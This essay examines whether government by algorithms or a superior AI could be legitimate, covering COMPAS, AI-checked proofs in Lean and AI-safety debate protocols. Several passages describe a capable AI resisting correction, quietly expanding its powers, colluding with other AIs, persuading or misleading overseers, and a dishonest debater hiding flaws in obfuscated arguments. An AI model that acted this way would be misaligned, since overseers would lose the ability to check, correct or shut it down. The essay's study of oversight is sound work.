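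Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, offers a standard that existing democracies have a better chance of meeting. Under it, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the people in power are entitled to that power and are using it properly. Lazar imagines a town that secretly picks 100 residents at random to be litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders someone to pick up a wrapper. Even if the stranger is a constable, Lazar thinks the town has failed to give him authority, because nobody can tell that he is one.

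On this view, officials owe explanations to the whole community as well as to the person affected. They must be able to say what rules they applied, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike, and who authorised them to decide. Juries largely meet this standard, because anyone can find out how a court chose the jurors, what evidence they heard and what the judge told them about the law. COMPAS doesn't meet it, because nobody outside Northpointe could find out what rule turned twelve arrests and the other answers into a high score.

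Such explanations can be useful even if they don't describe a program's inner workings. In Australia's Robodebt scandal, an automated system sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. A lawsuit revealed that the system had averaged their income over time, a rule that Lazar says it should not have applied.

Some critics reply that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would choose a drug that works over a less effective one that doctors understand better. Lazar answers that researchers can test drugs in controlled trials, and that doctors and patients usually want the same thing. Researchers can't always test government decisions this way, and governments don't always want what their citizens want. In criminal justice, it may also be impossible to check a prediction. If a judge jails someone because a program predicts that he would otherwise commit a crime,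 nobody will ever learn whether he would have. Testers can compare him with similar people whom judges released, but the comparison is imperfect because judges release the people who seem safest.

A competent voter in the referendum on AI rule could confirm that the count was honest and that everyone had a vote, so the referendum comes closer to meeting Lazar's standard than Danaher's. But Lazar also thinks that people governing themselves need some access to the reasons for what is done in their name. He compares a community without that access to someone who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. Voters who followed the enhanced woman's advice would have better grounds for expecting a good result than the person using horoscopes, but they would understand no better why the result was good.

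### Four remedies and Danaher's doubts about them

The most obvious remedy is to have a person review what the algorithm decides. A 1995 European directive gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and the law that replaced it contains a similar right. The scholars Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz have proposed that people also receive notice when an algorithm has singled them out, a hearing at which they can examine its logic, and an appeal to an impartial judge.

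Danaher doubts that review will work where nobody can interpret the program. Where experts can interpret it, he expects that citizens and courts will have to believe the experts, so rule by algorithm will give way to rule by experts. Abrahamson's complaint suggests that Danaher is right about courts. One popular way to explain a result is to tell people what would have changed it, for instance that Loomis would have scored a six with four fewer arrests. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that both this approach and publishing the details of a system leave people dependent in troubling ways.

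Danaher next considers his own earlier proposal to enhance everyone's ability to acquire knowledge. Even if this made everyone as capable as the best human reasoners, or slightly better, nobody could follow a program that weighs billions of pieces of data. He therefore suggests combining enhancement with review, so that the law would permit only algorithms the most capable people could understand, and enhancement would make everyone else as capable. He doubts that the treatments will arrive in time or reach everyone, and people would still have to study how the algorithms work.

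A third idea is for citizens to watch the authorities with cameras and wearable recorders, just as the authorities watch them. The engineer Steve Mann calls this "sousveillance", meaning watching from below. Danaher replies that a recording is only more data. Film of the sentencing hearing would show the judge citing Loomis's scores but not why they were high.

Finally, each citizen could have a personal AI assistant to explain the algorithms that affect her. Danaher objects that governments and large companies would still control the best data, and that most people would have to trust whoever built their assistant. He also mentions that in chess tournaments where people and computers play as teams, top human players may do worse because they overrule the computer too often. If the best human partner is one who defers to the computer, he argues, assistants might lead people to understand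 less.

The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a team is trying to win, while a citizen may be trying to learn. AI assistants have become common since Danaher wrote, and one could easily explain a scoring formula like the four-fact model to a defendant. Assistants from rival companies could also check each other's explanations. But assistants would help little with the enhanced woman's argument if it used ideas that no ordinary person could learn.

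Danaher also considers merging people's minds with the algorithms, which might let people understand the algorithms' reasoning. He suspects that people so closely joined to a shared network would no longer be the separate individuals for whose sake participation mattered.

### Whether opacity matters in itself

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that Danaher's account is too simple. In Volkov's view, opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties those in power owe the public.

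Court cases fit this view. In 1977 the US Supreme Court considered a death sentence that a Florida judge had based partly on a report the defence had not fully seen. According to the leading opinion, this violated the defendant's rights because he had no chance to deny or explain the information. According to *The contractual vacuum*, a court in The Hague ruled against a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud because it interfered with people's private lives in a way that was not transparent or foreseeable enough. In both cases the secrecy mattered because of a right that people already had. Loomis lost partly because the Wisconsin court thought that seeing the answers and the scores satisfied his right to accurate information.

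Volkov then argues that algorithms do not seem to have duties as human rulers do. If opacity is wrong only because it leads rulers to violate their duties, and an algorithm has none, the usual objection to opaque government is weaker against algorithms. Volkov concludes that anyone who thinks rule by algorithm is illegitimate needs a new argument.

Volkov's point makes little difference to cases like Loomis's, because a state keeps its duties when it uses a program, and a judge who owes a defendant an explanation still owes it after consulting software. The point matters more for the referendum, which would permanently let AI systems make every government decision. Unless those systems could have duties themselves, nobody would owe an explanation to a citizen who lost her home. That would be a reason to object to such a government rather than to hold it to a lower standard.

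### Reasons that are hidden and reasons beyond human minds

Under Rost's distinction between opacity and incomprehensibility, COMPAS was opaque because Northpointe hid a formula that people could have understood. The enhanced woman's argument might be incomprehensible even if she published every step. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes a common case in between, in which a system relies on statistical patterns so complex that even experts often cannot understand them. Better tools might one day explain such a system, so Rost would count it as opaque until it was clear that no human could understand any explanation of it.

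If researchers have spent ten years failing to understand a system, it may be hard to tell whether they need better tools or better brains. The system's owner would have a motive to claim that its reasoning was beyond everyone, since that would excuse the owner from explaining it.

Even reasons that are merely secret can be hard to uncover. Rost says that the Wisconsin court could not compel Northpointe to disclose its formula, and treats the warnings as an admission that the problem remained. But the court could have barred judges from using the scores until Northpointe published the formula. The company would then have had to publish it or lose customers.

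### Why central banks can be held to account

Rost describes three checks that keep central banks accountable even though few citizens can follow their reasoning. Banks publish minutes and hold press conferences, their governors must answer questions from legislators, and politicians can appoint someone else when a governor's term ends. These checks work because legislators, with help from their own economists, can tell whether inflation is near its target and whether a governor's explanation makes sense.

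The checks are also fairly independent. If a bank publishes uninformative minutes, legislators can still question its governor, and if he evades their questions, they can still oppose his reappointment. Rost argues that this independence would disappear if a governor were vastly more capable than everyone overseeing him. People would be unable to understand the minutes, judge his answers, or tell whether he had done well enough to be reappointed. All three checks depend on the same ability to judge performance, so they would fail together.

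Suppose three independent checks each catch 70 percent of a bank's serious mistakes. Only 2.7 percent of mistakes escape all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if no overseer can recognise half of the mistakes, and each check still catches 70 percent of the rest, about 51 percent escape. Adding a fourth check that is just as good reduces this only to about 50 percent. More committees and hearings cannot make up for overseers' inability to recognise these mistakes.

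Rost adds that a superior AI could foresee how people would measure its performance and could influence the results. He also says that replacing officials has no equivalent when the governor is not a person. The second claim is less convincing, because a government can replace one AI system with another, as Wisconsin could have replaced COMPAS, as long as it still has a working alternative.

How well the comparison with central banks holds therefore depends on the task. People can judge many results for themselves, however clever whoever governs them is, because they know whether they are hungry or whether the trains run. They would find it much harder to judge whether an AI had prevented a war that would otherwise have broken out thirty years later.

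### Which failures better institutions could fix

Rost tests six requirements of good government on an imaginary institution in which an AI far more capable than any human organisation has a limited task, such as checking that countries keep their treaties. Ordinary governments would keep all other powers, and humans could overrule the AI, replace it or decline to renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job.

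| Requirement | What would go wrong | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can assess the reasons for its power | Its reasons are beyond them | New theory |
| Accountability: it answers for its performance | Overseers cannot judge its performance | Better technology |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | It may be able to resist | Better technology |
| Non-domination: people can effectively challenge it | Its superior ability gives it unchecked power | New theory |
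| Limited scope: it does only what other bodies cannot | It is better at everything, so its powers grow | Better institutions |
| Resilience: government survives if it fails | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

The AI's powers could grow without any plot. Legislatures might give it more tasks because it did the first ones well. It might exceed its mandate in an emergency, and people might be grateful. The boundaries of its task might also be vague, since almost anything a country does could affect a treaty. Rost suggests a constitution that is hard to change, emergency rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle those boundaries. To avoid depending on one system, a state could use several AIs that check each other.

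These suggestions may solve less of the problem than the table implies. The body that polices the boundaries would have to recognise when the AI had crossed one, which might require the understanding that humans lack. Several AIs could help, but only if they did not share flaws and had no reason to cooperate against the people they served. Rost himself says that limits on the AI's scope would have to hold even when the AI could show that expanding its scope would be beneficial.

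An obvious objection is that the result is built in, because Rost requires that citizens be able to understand and challenge their rulers and then considers a ruler defined as being beyond their understanding. He replies that his framework does not condemn everything, since central banks largely pass the test of accountability and COMPAS partly fails the test of legitimacy. This does not answer the objection, because a framework can pass some institutions and still settle in advance the result for any ruler defined as beyond citizens' understanding.

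His other reply is better. He admits that his requirements come from democratic and republican theory, and for each one the AI fails, he asks whether the fault lies with the AI or with the requirement. This shows which requirements depend on rulers and ruled having similar minds, which is more useful than showing that such an AI fails them. Whether public reason and non-domination are among those requirements depends on exactly what each requires citizens to understand.

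### What public reason asks citizens to understand

Public reason is the idea that rules must be justifiable to everyone they are meant to bind. Its supporters often start from the thought that nobody is naturally subject to anyone else's authority, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains. John Rawls adds that political power needs a justification because it is always coercive. In his view, a state uses its power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. So a government may not ban work on Sundays simply because scripture forbids it.

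How much must citizens understand? *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* compares three possible standards:

- A reason is *shareable* if all citizens could accept it as a reason of their own.
- It is *accessible* if they could all assess it by standards they have in common, even if some found it unpersuasive.
- It is *intelligible* if they could see why the person offering it, given her own beliefs, regards it as a reason.

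The paper defends accessibility and argues that Rawls did too. A shareability requirement would exclude too many reasons, and an intelligibility requirement would exclude too few, since even an appeal to scripture is intelligible to an atheist.

Rawls also allowed governments to rely on the methods and findings of science when these are not controversial. Citizens can judge climate science by its record of predictions, so public reason does not seem to require them to follow every step of an argument, as long as the argument can be judged by standards they share.

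This makes the problem of incomprehensible reasons smaller than Rost suggests, but does not remove it. Suppose the enhanced woman predicts that AI rule would end hunger within twenty years. Voters could accept this prediction as they accept climate science. But if she also claims that a world under AI rule would be better, she would have to connect that claim to something ordinary people can recognise as valuable, such as less hunger. If the claim rested on values they could not be taught to grasp, they would have no common standard for assessing it, and under Rawls's principle it could not justify coercing them even if it were true.

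### What non-domination asks citizens to understand

Philip Pettit holds that people are free only if nobody has an unchecked capacity to interfere with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but he is not free, because his master could stop being kind. In the same way, an AI that never harmed anyone would still dominate people if they could not stop it.

All governments interfere with people, for instance by taxing them. Pettit argues that a state can do this without dominating its citizens if they share equally in controlling it. To control it, they need to notice when it is acting against their interests, or have someone notice for them, and they need an effective way to stop it. They do not need to follow its reasoning. A farmer can tell that a new dam has flooded his field without understanding the engineer's calculations, although he might need an expert to tell him whether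 the flood was avoidable.

Lazar rejects this idea of freedom because he thinks nobody could remove every possibility of interference, and nobody should want to. He understands freedom as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. By that measure, a sufficiently reliable AI might threaten people's freedom very little. Lazar would still object that the people it ruled were not its equals and did not govern themselves.

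Rost argues that republicans usually respond to domination by reforming the institution responsible, and that this cannot work when the source is a gap in ability. But greater ability does not by itself give someone power over others. A chess champion's skill, for example, gives her no control over her opponent's property. A superior mind gains power over people when it controls something they need, can resist their attempts to stop it, or can talk them into whatever it wants. Institutions might prevent the first, and perhaps the second, without closing the gap in ability.

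### A veto that requires no understanding

In the Roman republic, officials called tribunes could block the acts of other officials on behalf of the common people, and they did not have to refute anyone's argument to do so. A modern state could give a similar power to 500 citizens chosen by lot. They could block any decision of an AI government by majority vote, and they would not have to give a reason.

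This would partly meet Pettit's demand, because the AI's power would no longer be unchecked. But his comparison of the people to an editor suggests that a veto alone is not enough. An editor who cannot read and rejects articles by tossing a coin has power over the magazine but no influence on its quality, because writers can do nothing to please her. Citizens who blocked decisions at random would be in the same position.

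They would not have to choose at random, however, because they could block anything that took away their homes or could not be undone. The AI would then learn to avoid proposing such things. They would need to understand roughly how a decision would affect them, but not the reasons for it. The veto would be weakest against slow or hidden harms. An AI could take a hundred small steps, none of which seemed worth blocking, and reach a result that they would never have accepted.

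The citizens must also hold the veto as a group. If any one of 1,000 people could block a decision, and each blocked a random 1% of decisions, only about one decision in 23,000 would pass. Any stubborn person could also block decisions until everyone else met their demands, which would be a new kind of domination.

A veto also has to be usable. If an AI runs the hospitals and the power grid and nobody remembers how to run them without it, citizens who block its plans may harm themselves more than they restrain it. They also need a way to enforce their refusal against a system that may be able to ignore it. And if the AI can persuade them of anything, it can persuade them not to refuse. Human institutions could keep backup systems and trained staff, and could limit what the AI may say to the people deciding. Nobody knows whether such limits would hold against a mind much more capable than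 the people who designed them.

The referendum on AI rule gives voters a veto of this kind. Those who cannot follow the enhanced woman's argument can still vote no and keep whatever control they had. A yes vote would end that control permanently. By Pettit's standard, the voters would then live under domination even if AI rule turned out well, and even if they had all understood the argument for it.

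## Mathematical proofs accepted without being understood

People can have good reason to accept the conclusion of an argument they cannot follow. Mathematicians are often in that position, and they have found a way to check arguments without anyone having to understand them. If people could check the enhanced woman's month-long argument the same way, voters might not need to follow it or trust her.

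### The four colour theorem

According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using a computer. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of these. It would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The computer spent more than a thousand hours showing that any map containing one of these arrangements could be turned into a smaller map that also needed five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

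Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's proof of the four color theorem because nobody could check the computer's part by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof made mathematics partly experimental, since belief in the theorem now depended on a machine having run reliably. The rest of the proof was hard to check too. When Haken's son lectured on it at Berkeley, he found that listeners over forty distrusted the computer, while younger ones distrusted the hundreds of pages worked out by hand.

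In 2005 Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research dealt with both worries by finishing a version of the whole proof that the program Coq could check step by step. Thomas Hales later led a similar project for his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no packing of equal balls is denser than a grocer's pile of oranges. Referees had spent years on the original proof and would say only that they were 99 percent certain. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) describe the original proof as one that people could understand but hardly check.

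### How a proof checker works

Many recent AI proofs use a checker called Lean. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a person first defines an even number as twice some whole number. She then states the theorem and writes the proof. If the numbers are 2j and 2k, their sum is 2j + 2k, which equals 2(j + k), and j + k is a whole number. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows, by fixed rules, from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. If one step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

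The proof can come from anyone, including an unreliable AI system, because the kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote it. Readers have to trust the kernel instead of the author. It is short enough for experts to read, and programmers have written independent checkers to confirm its results. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how this checking also lets people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and combine them, confident that every piece is correct.

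Readers also have to trust that the formal statement means what they think it means. If a user means to define an even number as twice a whole number but forgets the word "whole", Lean will accept a proof that 7 is even, because 7 is twice 3.5 and the proof is valid under the definition she wrote.

Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the Lean code runs to 17.4 million lines. Reading one line a second without stopping would take about 201 days, but mathematicians can write the hypothesis itself in a few lines.

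A proof can pass a computer check and still be incomplete. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* describes an attempt to write the disproof in the proof-checking software Lean that filled gaps with placeholders. These passed the check but proved nothing. Another team completed a Lean version, but only by assuming the two deepest results that the disproof needed. It listed both as unproven assumptions, so readers could see what they had to take on trust.

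### What AI proved in late 2026

In six papers dated December 4, 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed spaces that match the sphere continuously but not smoothly. Two spaces match continuously, and topologists count them as the same, if their points can be paired so that the pairing is continuous in both directions. A smooth match requires the pairing to be smooth in both directions too. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which pairs each number with its cube. This pairing is continuous both ways, but its inverse, the cube root, has a vertical slope at zero and so is not smooth there. Another pairing of the same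 spaces might still be smooth, so a disproof has to rule out every possible smooth pairing.

The Lean proof establishes that at least one such space exists. GeekRadar reports that it uses only Lean's standard axioms and skips no steps. The proof does not cover the papers' other results, including the result that there are infinitely many of these spaces. The lead paper reaches its conclusion by a different argument, using tools that the mathematician Kim Morrison helped develop. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, is thrilled, but jokes that this argument has no Lean proof yet, "so maybe it is nonsense!" Fifty years earlier, mathematicians had doubted a proof because it involved a computer.

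Experts now accept results without reading the proofs. In October OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles must grow exponentially with their size. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) treats the hypothesis as false, although the blogger had not verified the proof. Two other researchers soon posted simpler versions of the proof for people who wanted to understand it.

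Sometimes people check a proof themselves. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables joining a group of towns. Computer scientists had spent decades looking for a method that finds one without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three credit the main ideas entirely to an AI model. They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it, and anyone who doubts it can ask them about it.

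People can also come to understand a proof some time after it appears. When OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that result for years, but she found the paper impossible to read without AI help. According to Aaronson in *Podcast about the Topic*, about a month later she had studied the proof closely with colleagues and an AI model and was giving talks on it. A government should therefore pay capable people to study the enhanced woman's argument for much longer than a month before concluding that nobody else can understand it.

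### Why mathematicians still want to understand

De Toffoli and Duede distinguish a proof that a machine can check from one that people can grasp, explain and build on. In September OpenAI announced an AI-generated answer to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a proof written in Lean. De Toffoli and Duede argue that the answer does not count as a solution until mathematicians have a proof they can understand.

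Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people who lack understanding cannot work out what they need to know. A voter might reply that she only needs the answer, just as a driver only needs to know whether a bridge will hold and can leave the reasons to engineers. But the driver may ask whether the bridge will carry her car when she should have asked whether it will do so in a flood. Voters in the referendum might likewise demand proof that AI rule would end hunger, and never think to ask how it would treat people who disobeyed.

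To protect human understanding, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears and explains the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must give the talk. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever the paper's technical merits.

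STOC's reasons are mostly practical. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone studies them. Such authors could not answer basic questions, and a conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another. The committee also feared receiving many mediocre papers, so it limited each author to five submissions and made submissions public, with authors' names. Even so, STOC lists 1,665 submissions for 2027, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years.

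A video is fairly weak evidence of understanding, since an author can rehearse a script that an AI system wrote, and nobody can interrupt a recording with a question. The rule would also do little about the enhanced woman, because it tests whether authors understand their own work, and she understands hers. Voters lack someone like themselves who understands it. If ordinary citizens took paid leave to study her argument, a government could adapt the rule by postponing the referendum until several of them could explain it in public and answer her opponents' questions. If none ever could, voters would at least know that they were relying entirely on her and her colleagues.

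### What a checker could do with an argument for succession

A checker certifies that a conclusion follows from its premises, which can be true or false. Here is a very short argument for AI rule:

1. AI rule would leave fewer people hungry than human government would.
2. Whichever government leaves fewer people hungry is better.
3. Therefore AI rule is better.

Lean would accept this, and would also accept it with "bald" in place of "hungry". Mathematicians can usually ignore this limitation because they share their axioms. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes in *Math 2.0* that people in his field disagree about which results are interesting but broadly agree about what counts as a correct proof. He says most other disciplines have nothing similar.

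A checker would be most useful for the steps between premises and conclusion. The enhanced woman's stake in the answer would not matter for those steps, because a valid proof is valid whoever wrote it. She would also have to state every premise, which might make her argument look weaker than it did on television. If it depended on 40 independent premises, each 98 percent likely to be true, the chance that all were true would be about 45 percent. If one were false, the conclusion could still be right, but the proof would no longer be a reason to believe it.

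Her opponents could use the checker too. If her premises contradicted one another, anyone could derive any conclusion from them, and a valid proof of "yes" would establish nothing. Her opponents could therefore look for a proof of "no" from the same premises. If they found one and Lean accepted it, voters would know, without following either proof, that at least one premise was false. If they found none, the premises might be consistent, or her opponents might not have looked hard enough.

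Forecasts are harder to check than mathematical proofs. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) imagines an AI system that designs a fusion power plant using principles no human has thought of. A proof that the plant is safe would apply to a mathematical model of the plant, and Sahai wants people to understand that model and the evidence for it before anyone starts building. Engineers could at least test samples of the plant's materials. A forecast that permanent AI rule would end hunger would depend on a model of how people and AI systems will behave for centuries, and the proof checker Lean could confirm only that hunger ends in the model.

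Guarantees about software are more promising, because a program can be described exactly. Designers might prove that an AI government's software cannot take anyone's home without a human judge's electronic signature. But people wanted the judge to make an informed decision, and the system might mislead the judge into signing. The definition of "home" might also leave out houseboats.

A proof checker such as Lean can help isolate the question of what is worth wanting, but it cannot answer it. Suppose voters accept that AI rule has a 95 percent chance of going well and a 5 percent chance of going terribly. On a simple expected-value calculation, they should vote yes only if the terrible outcome is less than 19 times as bad as the good outcome is good (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Lean can verify that figure, but voters must judge how bad it would be to live under a terrible government that nobody could ever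 remove, and they can think about that without a month of study. They may also reject weighing a permanent loss in this way.

Much therefore depends on who writes the definitions. OpenAI could not choose what the Poincaré conjecture meant, because mathematicians had settled that long before, and outsiders can compare the Lean statement with the familiar one. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) begins with that comparison. A good future, however, has no agreed definition. If the enhanced woman wrote both the definition and the proof, she could define "flourishing" so that people would count as flourishing under AI rule whatever happened to them, and hide this in thousands of lines of code. It would be safer for her critics to write the definitions before she started the proof, though they might leave out something so obvious that nobody had ever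 needed to mention it.

A voter may reject the conclusion even if the definitions are fair and the proof is valid. If she is surer that humanity should keep governing itself than that all 40 premises are true, she can reasonably conclude that at least one premise is false without knowing which. Mathematicians seldom treat a proof this way, because they are usually surer of their axioms than of any conjecture, but it is normal in ethics. Most people who hear an argument for killing one healthy patient to save five others with his organs decide that something is wrong with the argument. The enhanced woman could answer that slave-owners dismissed the case for abolition in the same way, and checking the proof in Lean could not settle which of the two comparisons fits the referendum.

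## Ordinary judges and voters facing stronger arguers

The enhanced woman could put only part of her case into a form that Lean can check. She would have to argue the rest in ordinary language to voters who reason much less well than she does. Those voters would learn little from watching her beat an ordinary opponent, but they might learn more if her opponent were as capable as she is.

AI researchers have studied this idea because they have a similar problem. Developers train AI systems partly by asking people to judge the systems' answers, and people cannot reliably judge answers they do not understand. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue against each other while a person decides which one wins.

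### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge chooses the system that said the most useful true things. One side can win only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie in such a debate than to refute a lie.

Suppose a traveller asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller has not heard everything that matters about either place, but if both debaters made the best points they could and Alice has no answer to the last one, the traveller can choose Bali with some confidence.

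The same method can expose a lie about a long calculation. Suppose Alice says there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are six. The judge can tell whether a single number is prime but has no time to check all sixteen, so she asks Alice how many of the seven are from 1 to 8 and how many are from 9 to 16.

1. Alice says that there are four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob says that the second figure is false.
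2. Alice says that there are two primes from 9 to 12 and one from 13 to 16. Bob disputes the figure for 9 to 12.
3. Alice says that there is one prime in 9 and 10, and one in 11 and 12. Bob disputes the figure for 9 and 10.
4. Alice says that 9 is prime and 10 is not. Bob says that 9 is not prime.

The judge sees that 9 is 3 × 3, so Alice loses. At every step, Alice's figures have to add up to her false total, so at least one of them must be false. Each step halves the range, so about twenty steps would be enough for a million numbers. The judge only has to add Alice's figures and check one number.

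### What a weak judge could settle in theory

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, to estimate how much debate could help. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that the time she needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube.

With one adviser, this judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone has found the right evidence. For example, if the question is whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, the adviser only has to show her the number 83.

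If two debaters argue as well as possible, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially long, and computer scientists generally think it is much larger than NP. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. A single adviser would have trouble proving that the first player can, because that player needs a good answer to every possible reply. Two perfect players can settle the question by playing one game, which the first player will win if she can force a win. The judge only needs to know the rules and count the score.

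The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and never make a bad move, and that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and say that only experiments can establish whether debate works with people. In their small experiment, the judge was a computer program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. When two debaters chose which pixels to reveal, its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

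### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob caught Alice because he knew the correct count for every part of the range. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. BlueDot Narrated's *Debate Update*, a recording of a 2020 post, describes tests with human debaters and judges. In these tests, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

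*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates obfuscation with large numbers. A computer can quickly establish that a number hundreds of digits long is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and says that none contains a factor. Alice and her opponent, Bob, both know that she is lying, but neither knows which range contains a factor. Bob has to guess which range to challenge, and if he guesses wrong, the judge will find nothing false there.

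In this example, Bob could show the judge the quick test instead of searching for the factor. A debater on a political question may have no such test. The enhanced woman's equally capable opponent might be rightly sure that her month-long argument was wrong, but lose because he could not say which step had failed.

One response is to demand more from the person making the argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win after a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one who takes exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. That would be slow for a month-long argument, and impossible if some of its steps used ideas that people cannot learn.

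Prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, avoids this by giving the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller parts, and a person judges only the last one.

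Suppose Alice and Bob are debating an argument with ten parts, one of which is false, and neither can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice will probably choose a true part, so his estimate will be off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again among ten smaller parts, his error shrinks to 0.01. Alice's reward depends on how large an error she exposes, so she gains almost nothing. Bob can therefore defeat a false argument without finding the flaw.

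But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by casting a little doubt on many of their parts. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts add up to only a small doubt about its conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. If each study has at most a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that the majority finding is wrong is at most 8 percent. An argument that needs all 40 of its premises is much less stable. If each has a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 80 percent.

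A correct argument for AI rule could therefore fail in this kind of debate because it depended on too many separate steps. If a decision can't be reversed, rejecting a good argument is probably a better mistake than accepting a bad one, since voters can still hear a more stable argument later.

The protocol is also practical only when each claim divides into a few parts, because the bound on Bob's computing effort grows exponentially with the number of parts, by a factor of about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by a faulty definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error.

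### Experiments with human judges

These protocols also assume that the judge gets the last step right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments, which had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help judges answer questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. But Kenton and colleagues found the same year that, without a hidden text, judges who heard a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered on their own.

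Hiding the text from the judge makes the judge less informed than the debaters, but not less intelligent. The judge may understand the right passage as soon as a debater quotes it. The voters in the referendum could have every page of the enhanced woman's argument and still be unable to judge it.

More recent experiments have used questions on which people already have opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about Covid-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged whether factual claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical masks. In some sessions they heard two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and in others they questioned one AI adviser who argued for an answer chosen at random. Each format produced 448 usable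 sessions.

Carro and colleagues asked 507 people questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. They selected participants so that roughly half began with a false belief about the general topic. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

| Judges | Correct before and after a debate | Correct before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
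| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
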